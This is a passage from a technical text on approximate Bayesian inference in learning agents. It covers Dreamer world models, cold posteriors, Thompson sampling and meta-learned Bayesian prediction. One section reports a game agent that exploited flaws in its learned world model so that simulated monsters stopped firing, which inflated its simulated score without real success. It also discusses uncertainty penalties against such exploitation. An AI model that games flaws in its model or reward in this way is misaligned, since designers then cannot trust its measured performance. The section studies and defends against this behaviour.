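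### Ensembles and dropout

The methods so far assume the world model is known. If the model is a neural network with millions of weights, the agent should also be uncertain about those weights, but computing an exact posterior over them is infeasible. An *ensemble* is a substitute that requires less computation. Designers train several networks, usually from different random starting weights, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that there isn't enough data to determine the answer. *Monte Carlo dropout* uses a single network, switches off a random selection of its units for each prediction, and measures how much the predictions vary.

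Neither procedure computes a posterior. Suppose each member of an ensemble has one adjustable number, the probability that a coin lands heads, and all members train on the same ten tosses, seven of them heads. Every member ends up at 0.7, so the members agree exactly, but the Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior has a standard deviation of 0.13. If each member trained on its own random resample of the ten tosses, the standard deviation across members would be about 0.14, which is close to the Bayesian answer. But if all ten tosses had been heads, every resample would be identical and the members would again agree exactly, while the posterior would have a standard deviation of 0.08.

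Large networks trained from different starting points usually disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which makes ensembles useful. But their disagreement depends on how training generalises, not on a prior and a likelihood. With dropout, the spread of predictions also depends on how many units the designer switches off, and if that number is fixed, the spread need not shrink as data accumulate.

### Whether errors accumulate

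An agent that approximates its belief after every observation carries the errors from each update into the next. Boyen and Koller studied when these errors make the belief useless. Their agent applies the Bayes filter exactly for one step, then replaces the result with a simpler belief. For example, when tracking cars on a freeway, it might keep a separate belief for each car, even though traffic links their positions. With exact updates, separate variables quickly become correlated. In one of their small networks with few connections, all the variables were correlated with each other after three steps.

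Their main result is that random change in the world erases old errors. They define the *mixing rate* $\gamma$ by taking the two starting states whose next-state distributions overlap least, and measuring that overlap. If two beliefs pass through the same transition rule, the KL divergence between them shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\gamma$. The next observation doesn't increase the divergence on average. So if each approximation adds at most $\varepsilon$, the expected error after any number of steps is at most

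$$\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

If a tiger changes doors with probability 0.1, the two next-state distributions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which overlap by $\gamma = 0.2$. An agent that adds 0.01 nats of error at each step therefore has an expected error of at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 nats, however long it runs. If the tiger never moves, $\gamma$ is zero and there is no bound. A fixed parameter, such as the accuracy of the agent's hearing, also has $\gamma = 0$, so errors in the agent's belief about it can accumulate indefinitely.

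The basic bound is weak for large systems. With 20 independent facts that each flip with probability 0.1, each fact has a mixing rate of 0.2, but the rate for the whole system is at most about 0.0001. Boyen and Koller show that the rate is 0.2 again if the agent's approximate belief treats the facts as independent. If the parts interact, with each depending on at most $r$ parts and influencing at most $q$, the guaranteed rate is $(\gamma/r)^q$. For $r = q = 2$, the guaranteed rate is 0.01, and the bound on the tiger agent's error would rise from 0.05 to 1 nat. In tests on models of a water purification plant and freeway traffic, the method ran orders of magnitude faster than exact filtering and lost little accuracy.

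The theorem bounds the approximate belief's error relative to the exact posterior under the same world model, so it doesn't limit the error caused by a wrong model. The bound also applies only to the average error, and the error after an unlikely series of observations can be much larger. Each approximation must give some probability to every state that remains possible. If a particle filter assigns zero probability to the true state, its KL divergence is infinite and the bound no longer applies.

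### A learned belief state in Dreamer

Dreamer combines several of these methods in a world model learned from experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, report that the third version of their algorithm beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings. It was also, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed curriculum.

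At each time $t$, a network computes a *recurrent state* $h_t$ from its previous value, the previous latent $z_{t-1}$ and the previous action. (Here $h$ is a vector of numbers, not a hypothesis.) The latent $z_t$ is a set of discrete variables, and Dreamer computes two distributions over it:

$$\underbrace{p(z_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{before the observation}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)}_{\text{after the observation } x_t}.$$

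These correspond to the prediction and correction steps of the Bayes filter, but both are outputs of trained networks. The network for $q$, called the encoder, performs amortised inference. Dreamer samples $z_t$ from $q$ and uses it with $h_t$ to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. It trains its policy on imagined futures, which it generates by sampling from $p$ instead because imagined steps have no observations.

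The training loss for each step is

$$-\log p(x_t, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, h_t) + \max\!\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big) + 0.1\,\max\!\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ records whether the episode continues. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the distribution inside it as fixed. The middle term therefore moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, and the last term moves the encoder's output towards the prediction. Without the clipping at 1 nat, and with a weight of 1 on both terms, the updates would follow the evidence lower bound. *KL balancing*, the use of different weights, dates from the second version of Dreamer, and *MuDreamer* (2024) describes its purpose as learning an accurate predictor.

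Clipping the KL loss at 1 nat prevents a trivial solution in which the latent is easy to predict because it contains no information, but it also lets the predictor stay miscalibrated. Suppose the latent records one yes-or-no fact that is true 85% of the time, and the encoder is always certain of the answer after the observation. If the predictor gives the fact a probability of 0.50, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats whether or not the fact is true. This is below the threshold, so the loss doesn't correct the predictor. The loss has an effect only when the predictor gives the actual outcome a probability below 0.37. This matters less in a latent with many unpredictable variables, because their divergences add up and the total is more likely to exceed the threshold.

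The weight of 0.1 makes the encoder's output too confident. If the decoder were fixed, the clipping inactive and the encoder free to produce any distribution, the output that minimised this step's loss would be

$$q(z_t) \propto p(z_t \mid h_t)\; p(x_t, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, h_t)^{10}.$$

This is tempering with $\eta = 10$, so each observation counts ten times. A single report that should multiply the odds by 5.67 would instead multiply them by about 34 million. But these choices are part of why Dreamer works. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, removed its stabilising techniques one at a time and found that the KL objective contributed the most.

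### Where Dreamer stops following Bayes' rule

Dreamer has a distribution over its latent state but learns only one set of weights, with no posterior over other weights that would fit its experience equally well. Conditionalization would count each observation once, but Dreamer updates its weights by gradient steps on experience that it replays many times, so an observation's effect depends on the learning rate and the number of replays.

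Dreamer also learns what the latent represents, instead of using a hidden state specified in advance. Training shapes the latent to help reconstruct observations and predict rewards, so $q$ is a belief about a variable whose meaning changes during training. The latent may omit facts that matter to a different task. Dreamer predicts the variables in the latent independently of one another, given $h_t$. If one variable recorded the tiger's side and another the reward's, half of the imagined futures could have the tiger and the reward behind the same door. The loss pushes the encoder toward storing both facts in one variable, which avoids this error.

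Finally, Dreamer does not revise its beliefs about the past. *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) illustrates the problem with a person who tells you that a box contains a hamster, but when the box opens, a cat jumps out. You would normally conclude that the person had lied. A learner that can't change its earlier belief must explain the cat by a change in the world, so it learns that hamsters can turn into cats. *Smoothing* fixes this by using later observations to correct beliefs about earlier states.

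To measure the effect, Becker and Neumann trained one learner with smoothing and another with Dreamer's inference scheme on data from a simple system with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. The learner with smoothing recovered the true amount of noise, while the other greatly overestimated it and had about ten times as much error in its estimate of how the state changed. They argue that this extra noise accidentally helps Dreamer by making the learned model less sensitive to its own errors. Performance fell when they added smoothing to the existing architecture without redesigning it.

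Their redesigned model uses exact Kalman smoothing in a learned latent space and dropout for uncertainty about the weights. It matched the Dreamer-type model on standard control tasks, which have little randomness, and did better when they hid parts of the image, removed observations or combined sensors that reported at different rates. The smoothing is exact only within the latent space, since a neural network still maps images into it. *KalMamba* (2024), on more efficient models of this kind, notes that a tight evidence lower bound requires smoothed beliefs.

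### Attempts to add uncertainty to imagined futures

Other researchers have kept Dreamer's architecture and added an ensemble to show when its predictions are unreliable. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated control tasks. The researchers trained five networks to predict the next latent, then had the model predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting points. They measured the true error by running the same actions in the simulator and comparing the body positions.

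From unfamiliar starting points, the five networks disagreed strongly at first, as they should. But their disagreement soon fell to the same level as from familiar starting points, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Plots of the latent states suggest that this happened because the imagined futures drifted towards situations common in training, where the networks agreed, whether or not the real system would have gone there. The model also predicted too much reward. Berger and colleagues treat the plots as observations rather than proof, and haven't yet established what causes the drift.

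When a model predicts an imagined future, it has no observations and relies on a learned transition rule. Different starting points then lead to similar predictions because the model has lost the information that distinguished them. This looks like the forgetting in Boyen and Koller's theorem, but it has the opposite effect. In the theorem, the transition rule is correct and observations keep arriving, so an approximate belief stays near the exact one.

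*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) modifies Dreamer, which normally follows one sampled future from each starting point, to follow several, called particles. One particle can then represent a predator chasing the agent and another a predator moving to intercept it. In a small pursuit game where a perfect score is 0, the average score was −8.79 with two particles, −9.43 with four, and −9.21 for the best baseline. The 0.42 advantage with two particles is weak evidence that they help, because each average comes from five training runs, whose spread implies a standard error of about 0.47 if the runs are independent. The baseline also used Gaussian latents, whereas Dreamer's usual discrete latents can already represent separate alternatives.

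A fuller version, designed to discard unpromising futures, scored far worse, at −26.84 and −53.78 in its two configurations. A particle filter weights its particles by how well they explain an observation, but an imagined future has no observation to explain. Wong's method instead kept the futures that scored highest on predicted value plus a bonus for disagreement within an ensemble. The ensemble's members soon made nearly identical predictions, so the bonus had little effect, and errors in the predicted values made the method favor unrealistically good futures. Selecting particles by value lets the agent's goals influence what it expects to happen, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

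Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), moves further from the Bayes filter. One network learns to compress video frames into representations and is then frozen. A second network learns to predict the next representation from earlier representations and actions by removing noise from it. The model has no recurrent latent with a distribution before and after each observation, and its training loss has no KL terms. Its uncertainty appears only in the variety of futures it generates, so an engineer who wants the probability of an event has to generate many futures and count how often the event occurs. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play, which suggests that a world model can support difficult behavior without an explicit belief state.

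### Predicting without probabilities

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that world models should abandon explicit probabilities. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed a model that assigns each possible outcome an *energy*, a number that is low if the outcome fits the situation and high if it doesn't. To turn energies into probabilities, a model has to divide by a sum over every possible outcome, which nobody can compute when the outcomes are all possible videos. But an agent can choose an outcome that fits well just by comparing energies.

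LeCun also objects to predicting every detail. A model that predicts the pixels of a street scene has to predict how every leaf moves, although almost none of that movement affects what a driver should do. His Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) instead predicts an abstract representation of what comes next, which, as *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* explains, avoids modelling unpredictable noise. This creates a risk that the model will learn a representation that never changes, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. Training must therefore also force the representation to carry information. Dreamer uses clipping to address the same risk.

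The proposal reduces the computation needed for prediction, but an agent sometimes needs more than a ranking. In the Tiger problem, an agent could infer from the energies that the tiger is more likely to be on the left, but not whether the probability is 0.85, when it should keep listening, or 0.97, when it should open the right-hand door. Designers could train a separate component to make that decision, or convert the energies into probabilities for the few outcomes that matter. The conversion requires a sum over possible outcomes, which is impossible for videos but has only two terms when there are two doors. Designers would still need to check the resulting probabilities against outcomes, because energies trained only to rank alternatives may not be calibrated.

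## What goes wrong when approximate beliefs guide prediction and choice

Some neural networks predict better with a deliberately distorted posterior than with the most faithful approximation available, even though designers usually want an approximate belief to be as close as possible to the exact posterior. When an agent acts on its beliefs, even a small error in them can lower its reward for as long as it runs.

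### Cold posteriors

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. To make a prediction, it averages the predictions of many networks sampled from its posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that this average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. It did better when they replaced the posterior with a sharper distribution,

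$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T},$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the training data and $T$ for a "temperature". At $T=1$ this is the Bayesian posterior. A *cold posterior* has a temperature below 1 and counts the data $1/T$ times, so at $T=0.1$ each training image counts as ten. It also sharpens the prior, whereas tempering changes only the likelihood.

Wenzel and colleagues tested two classifiers, one for small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and one for film reviews (IMDB). The photograph classifier did best at temperatures below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 it did better than with either the Bayesian posterior or ordinary training. The review classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

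An inaccurate sampler could have caused this, so they also tested small networks on data generated from the prior, where $T=1$ must be best on average. There the sampler performed best at $T=1$ and agreed closely with a more exact method. They then suspected the prior. When they drew weights from it at random, a typical network assigned nearly all photographs to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect.

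Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges on the exact posterior if run long enough. They used 512 specialised processors, and CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. At $T=1$, the Bayesian average was more accurate than a single network or an ensemble of 50. For film reviews, $T=1$ was also more accurate than any other temperature they tried.

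Izmailov and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to *data augmentation*, which adds flipped and cropped copies of each photograph during training. A likelihood that counts each photograph once may understate how much evidence the copies provide, and a lower temperature compensates for this. When they turned augmentation off in the earlier team's code, the effect disappeared. Augmentation can't explain the earlier result for film reviews, which didn't use it. The two teams used different priors and samplers for that task, so comparing their results doesn't show what caused the difference.

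*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) then reproduced the effect with each of three factors alone: data augmentation, the prior, and curation, which can mean keeping only images whose labels people agree on.

### Cooling as a correction for a bad approximation

A fourth cause is the approximation itself. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) study linear regression with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no augmentation. They prove that the mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent, makes predictions too uncertain on average for inputs like those in the training data, even though it usually makes beliefs about the weights too narrow.

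Suppose a model predicts an output from a weighted sum of its inputs, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. In the training data, all the inputs are always equal, so the data reveal only the sum of the weights. Suppose they are informative enough to reduce the exact variance of a prediction for such an input from 1 to 0.01. (The inputs in the table have length 1.)

| Variance of the prediction | Exact posterior | Mean-field, 2 weights | Mean-field, 1,024 weights |
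|---|---|---|---|
| Input like the training data | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Input at right angles to it | 1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

With 1,024 weights, the data barely constrain any single weight. In the exact posterior, errors in the weights cancel out in the sum, but the mean-field approximation ignores this relation and remains almost as uncertain as the prior. Cooling multiplies its variance by $T$, and a temperature of 0.011 restores the right uncertainty for familiar inputs. The same temperature would make predictions for unfamiliar inputs about a hundred times too certain. With two weights, the approximation is far too certain about unfamiliar inputs even without cooling, and correcting this would require a temperature of 50.

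Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in standard regression datasets. A temperature below 1 brought the approximation closest to the exact posterior on familiar inputs, but the best temperature for unfamiliar inputs was higher, often above 1. The best temperature therefore depends on which inputs the model will receive.

In neural networks, the mean-field approximation can also get the average prediction wrong. As a network gets wider, the approximation can eventually stop depending on the data. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, ask whether tempering the likelihood can fix this in linear networks with one hidden layer of $M$ units. They set the temperature proportional to $1/M^c$ for some constant $c$, so that it falls as the network widens.

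Suppose the exact posterior moves a prediction three quarters of the way from the prior to the least-squares fit and reduces its variance from 1 to 0.25. In the limit of infinite width, a temperature proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ can reproduce the prediction but leaves the variance at 1. A temperature proportional to $1/M$, which earlier work recommended, can reproduce the variance but moves the prediction all the way to the least-squares fit. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that no schedule of this form reproduces both the prediction and the variance.

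These results show that an improvement from cooling is not, by itself, evidence against the exact posterior. They don't establish what caused the original effect, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use a mean-field approximation.

### Averaging when the inputs change

Even a faithful posterior can predict badly when the inputs differ from the training data. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) took the networks from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study and tested them on corrupted photographs. On ordinary photographs, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single network with the most probable weights. On heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

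The cause is weights that the training data never constrained. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every training image. Black pixels have the value zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the likelihood, and the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. A network sampled from the posterior therefore has random weights for the corners, which affect its predictions only when a corrupted image has bright corners. Ordinary training penalizes large weights, which pushes these weights to zero, so the corners don't affect the fitted network's predictions.

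Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't cancel the random contributions. Suppose an internal unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and that its input for a certain digit is −1, so it should output 0. If 100 corner pixels become fully bright, and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.3, they add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the unit's input, which raises its average output to 0.76. In a linear model the contributions would average to zero, so the mean prediction wouldn't change.

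Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem with black pixels arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. Noise is especially harmful because it breaks such regularities. Ensembles mostly avoid the problem because each member is a fitted network whose unused weights have shrunk towards zero. They are therefore more robust here partly because they are less faithful to the posterior.

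Cooling to $T=0.01$ helped with some kinds of noise in the digits but made little difference on average. A prior with low variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary worked better. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in many tests, though they still did worse than a single fitted network on images with altered contrast. Bayes' rule had correctly left the original networks uncertain about weights they had no evidence about, and the error came from a prior under which bright corners were likely to matter.

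### Beliefs that decide what to try next

An agent with an exact posterior can work out its beliefs first and decide what to do with them later. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner (2021) point out in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* that an agent with an approximate posterior can't separate these steps, because the decision determines which features of the posterior the approximation must preserve. If the agent also gathers its own data, an error in its beliefs affects what it learns next.

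Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found a cold posterior effect in agents that learn to predict the total future reward of each action. In small versions of Atari games, the agents' scores, averaged over 50 runs, were higher at lower temperatures, even in the game for which the researchers had tuned the agent's settings at $T=1$. The effect also appeared in a task designed to require exploration. These results are surprising because excessive confidence should be especially harmful to such an agent, which may stop exploring too early.

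The agents used no data augmentation, and van der Vaart and colleagues blame the prior and the likelihood. Trained networks had more very large weights than the usual Gaussian prior allows for, and their prediction errors didn't follow the assumed Gaussian distribution. Switching to a Laplace prior, which makes large weights more probable, improved performance.

An agent with a correct prior and likelihood can still explore badly if it only approximates the posterior. This is easy to analyse in Thompson sampling, where the agent acts on one hypothesis drawn from its posterior. The agent's *regret* is the expected reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. Under standard assumptions, the regret of exact Thompson sampling over $n$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt n$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

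Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that an approximation with a small constant error can make regret grow in proportion to $n$. Suppose option 1 pays 0.6 on average and option 2 pays 0.5. An approximation can go wrong in two ways.

An agent with an approximate posterior can explore too much. After many trials, the exact posterior probability that option 1 is better is close to 1. An approximation that puts this probability at only 95.1% has a KL divergence from the exact posterior of just 0.05 nats. But an agent that chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being better will still choose option 2 on 4.9% of steps, no matter how much data it collects, and lose about 4,900 units of reward over a million steps.

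Approximation can also make an agent explore too little. Suppose the agent starts out 95% sure that option 2 is better, and believes that option 1 pays the same as option 2 plus an unknown difference, so trying option 2 reveals nothing about which is better. An approximation that rounds the 95% up to certainty has an error of only 0.051 nats, measured in the direction that variational inference minimises. The agent then never tries option 1, so the exact posterior stays at 95% and the error stays at 0.051. The agent loses 0.1 on every step, or 100,000 over a million steps.

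These theorems show that a small divergence doesn't guarantee low regret. They don't show that every approximation with such an error fails.

Forced exploration fixes the second failure. At step $t$, the agent chooses at random with a probability such as $1/t$ and otherwise follows its approximate posterior. This adds only about 14 random choices in a million steps, but their number grows without limit, so the agent eventually learns that option 1 is better. Once the exact posterior gives option 2 a probability of 0.001, an agent following an approximation within 0.051 nats of it chooses option 2 at most about 2% of the time. This share approaches zero as the posterior becomes more certain.

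Forcing an agent to make some random choices doesn't help if it already explores too much, because it isn't short of evidence. In simulations, Phan and colleagues widened an exact posterior by multiplying its standard deviations by 4.5, or narrowed it by multiplying them by 0.3. Both changes increased regret over 100 steps, but forced exploration reduced regret only for the narrowed posterior. Forced exploration also helped mean-field inference and a five-member ensemble in a problem with 50 options.

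### Why the apparent best option disappoints

Errors can mislead an agent even if it makes only one choice. Suppose forty options are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of forty such errors averages about 2.2, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will overrate it by about 2.2 on average, even though each individual estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

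They also showed that an agent escapes it by comparing exact posterior means. If $v_i$ is the value of option $i$ and $D$ is everything the agent has observed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v_{i^*} \mid D] = \max_i \mathbb{E}[v_i \mid D],$$

where $i^*$ is the option with the highest posterior mean. The agent's choice depends only on $D$, which the posterior means already take into account, so learning which option won adds no information. The agent may still be disappointed in a particular case, but not on average over the situations its prior describes.

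The posterior mean shrinks each estimate towards the prior. Suppose the options' true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates' errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of forty estimates averages 3.06. Because error accounts for half the variance in the estimates, the posterior mean is half the estimate, or 1.53 on average, which is also the chosen option's average true value.

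An agent that approximates its posterior means is again subject to the optimizer's curse, so it tends to overestimate the value of the option it chooses. If its calculations add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each mean, it will expect 1.87 from its choice but get 1.25 on average. It can correct this by treating each computed mean as noisy evidence about the exact one and shrinking it again, this time by a third. To do this, it must know roughly how large its computational errors are and how widely the exact means vary.

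### Subtracting a margin of error

One proposal from the alignment community is to subtract a margin from each estimate before choosing. The margin grows with the number of options in serious contention. With about 40 options, the agent would subtract two standard deviations of the estimate's error, and with 200,000 it would subtract five. This favors options whose values the agent can estimate reliably.

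If all the errors are the same size, the margin lowers every estimate equally and doesn't change the choice. If the errors differ in size, the margin can give a very different ranking from shrinkage. The table shows three of forty options, whose true values again vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

| Option | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | After shrinkage | After subtracting two deviations |
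|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.28 | 0.8 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.0 |

Shrinkage ranks the options A, B, C, while the margin ranks them C, B, A. The margin penalizes C too little because it doesn't account for how implausible a true value near 8 would be. Shrinkage gives the higher expected reward if the agent knows how the true values vary. The margin is a reasonable rule of thumb when the agent has no good prior, or when overrating an option would be much worse than missing a good one.

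Under the same proposal, an ideal Bayesian needs only probabilities, but an agent with limited computation would also have to track how far each probability might be wrong. In the proposal, this second kind of uncertainty, called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, matters when the agent compares many options but not when it considers a single bet.

The first part of the claim is partly right, because a bounded agent does need to know more than its estimate. For example, it may need to correct a 50% probability that came from a hurried calculation, but not one that came from a fair coin. However, this extra information is an ordinary probability distribution over what a longer calculation would give, which is a case of the logical uncertainty discussed earlier. Once the agent has used it to shrink its estimates, it can choose by expected value as usual. Knight used his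 term for uncertainty that nobody can measure, whereas the proposal measures uncertainty with standard deviations.

An agent can overvalue a bet whether it is considering one or many. Suppose it has to choose only between option C and a certain payment of 1. It estimates C's value at 8, but C's expected value is 0.80, so it should take the payment. The agent would avoid the optimizer's curse with any number of options if it first corrected each estimate for what a high result implies about that estimate's error. Without that correction, having more options increases the harm from a mistake it could already make with one.

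### Planners that exploit errors in a world model

Planning involves comparing far more than forty options. Twenty yes-or-no decisions produce about a million plans. If all of them were equally good and their errors were independent, the planner would overestimate the value of the plan it chose by about 4.9 standard deviations of the error. Real plans share steps, so their errors aren't independent, but an optimizer can also choose a plan that depends entirely on a flaw in the world model.

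In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a game in which monsters shoot fireballs. When the model's predictions were almost deterministic, the agent exploited a flaw in the model by moving in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where random play lasted 210. Making the model's predictions more random made its flaws harder to exploit, and the agent survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

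A more targeted defence is to penalize uncertain predictions. In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed that the planner should maximise

$$\hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a margin of error applied at every step. If the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's errors, a plan's expected real reward can't be lower than its penalised value. Nobody knows the size of those errors for a learned model, so designers usually estimate $u$ from an ensemble of networks.

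The penalty fails if the networks make the same mistake. In the Dreamer experiments by Berger and colleagues, disagreement fell while the real error grew, so a penalty based on disagreement would have shrunk as the predictions got worse.

Penalizing uncertain predictions has improved results for agents that learn only from recorded data, but perhaps not because it stops them from exploiting model errors, as the designers of these methods proposed. In 2024, Anya Sims and colleagues gave such agents a perfect world model, which has no errors to exploit, and the existing methods still failed. The researchers traced the failure to the use of short imagined futures. The agent has to assign a value to states that it reaches only on the last imagined step, but it never trains on what happens after them, so it can go on overrating them. The uncertainty penalty can discourage the agent from heading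 for such states when the model is learned, but a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalize.

A penalty also steers the agent away from unfamiliar plans that would have worked. If the agent can try plans safely, it may do better without the penalty, because trying a plan it overrated gives it the observations it needs to correct its model. An agent that learns only from recorded data never gets those observations, and if one failure would be disastrous, they come too late.

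## Neural networks that learn to compute posteriors

Designers can build Bayes' rule, or an approximation to it, into an agent, but a neural network can also learn to compute posteriors without being programmed to. When a network is trained to predict sequences from many tasks, the predictions with the lowest loss are those of a Bayesian who is unsure which task produced the sequence.

### Why training on prediction leads to Bayes' rule

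Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4 and half from a coin with probability 0.7, and the sequences aren't labeled by coin. Of the sequences that begin with heads, 64% come from the second coin, because it lands heads more often. The next toss after an initial heads therefore lands heads $0.64 \times 0.7 + 0.36 \times 0.4 = 59\%$ of the time. A network that learns this frequency gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, although it has only matched its predictions to the data.

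Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Training draws a task $\theta$ from a distribution $P(\theta)$ and then a sequence of observations from that task. The loss at each step is the network's surprise, $-\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is its prediction and $x_{<t}$ is everything observed before step $t$. The average loss at that step is

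$$\sum_{x_{<t}} P(x_{<t}) \Big[ H\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) \Big].$$

The entropy $H$ doesn't depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero for every history. The network's prediction is then

$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}),$$

which is the *posterior predictive distribution*, the average of the tasks' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. The distribution of training tasks serves as the prior. Researchers call this kind of training *meta-learning*, because the network learns how to learn about each new task. Its weights stay fixed after training, and only its memory changes as observations arrive.

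The result requires a network that can represent the optimal predictions, with enough memory for whatever they depend on. Training must also reach the minimum of the loss, using enough sequences to represent the task distribution. The loss weights each history by how often it occurs. If a history makes up one in a million training cases, an error of 1 nat there adds only a millionth of a nat to the average loss, so training does little to correct it. Errors on sequences longer than those in training don't affect the loss at all.

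The test tasks must also come from the training distribution. If someone gives the two-coin network a fair coin, the ideal network becomes nearly certain that the probability of heads is 0.4, just as the agent with those two false hypotheses did earlier. Even perfect training would produce this error, because it makes the network Bayesian only with respect to its training tasks.

### Trained networks compared with exact Bayesian agents

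*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on fourteen tasks whose optimal solutions can be calculated. Ten required predicting observations such as coin tosses, and four required choosing between two slot machines. The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads one observation at a time and stores information in a fixed-size memory. After training on 20-step episodes, the networks made predictions and earned rewards almost indistinguishable from those of the exact Bayesian agents.

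Mikulik and colleagues also compared the LSTM's internal states with those of a Bayesian. For a coin of unknown bias, a Bayesian needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails. They trained one network to translate the LSTM's memory into the Bayesian's state and another to do the reverse. They could generally recover the Bayesian's state and the right outputs from the LSTM's memory, but the reverse translation was less reliable, probably because the LSTM stores more than it needs. For example, "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" give the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states. The loss doesn't penalize the network for storing such unnecessary details.

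In some tasks, the states of untrained LSTMs also translated well. A large random network tends to end up in a different state for each history, so a translator can recover the counts from that state even though the network doesn't use them for prediction. Finding a posterior in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network computes with it.

### Tasks with known posteriors

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduces similar tests for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer uses *attention* to retrieve information from any earlier position in its input. The tests, called "Bayesian wind tunnels", have exact posteriors and far too many possible tasks for a network to memorise.

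In one test, each sequence has a hidden one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such mappings. After 16 pairs, a new input could have any of the four unused outputs, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of 0.25 and has an entropy of 2 bits. In another test, the network must track a hidden state that moves among five possibilities according to random rules. The rules change with every sequence, and the network receives them at the start. The Bayes filter gives the exact answer.

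The main measure is the average difference between the entropy of the network's predictions and the exact entropy. For transformers with about 2.7 million parameters, it was 0.003 bits on the mapping task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden-state task. Matching entropies don't prove that the beliefs match, since an agent that is 85% sure the tiger is on the left has the same entropy as one that is 85% sure it is on the right. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also report KL divergences of 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the mapping task and 0.0001 nats in the hidden-state task. The second figure is inconsistent with the total variation distance of 0.018 they report for the same task, because a divergence that small implies a distance of at most 0.015, even under the looser of the two common definitions. At least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different measurement, although either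 would indicate a close match.

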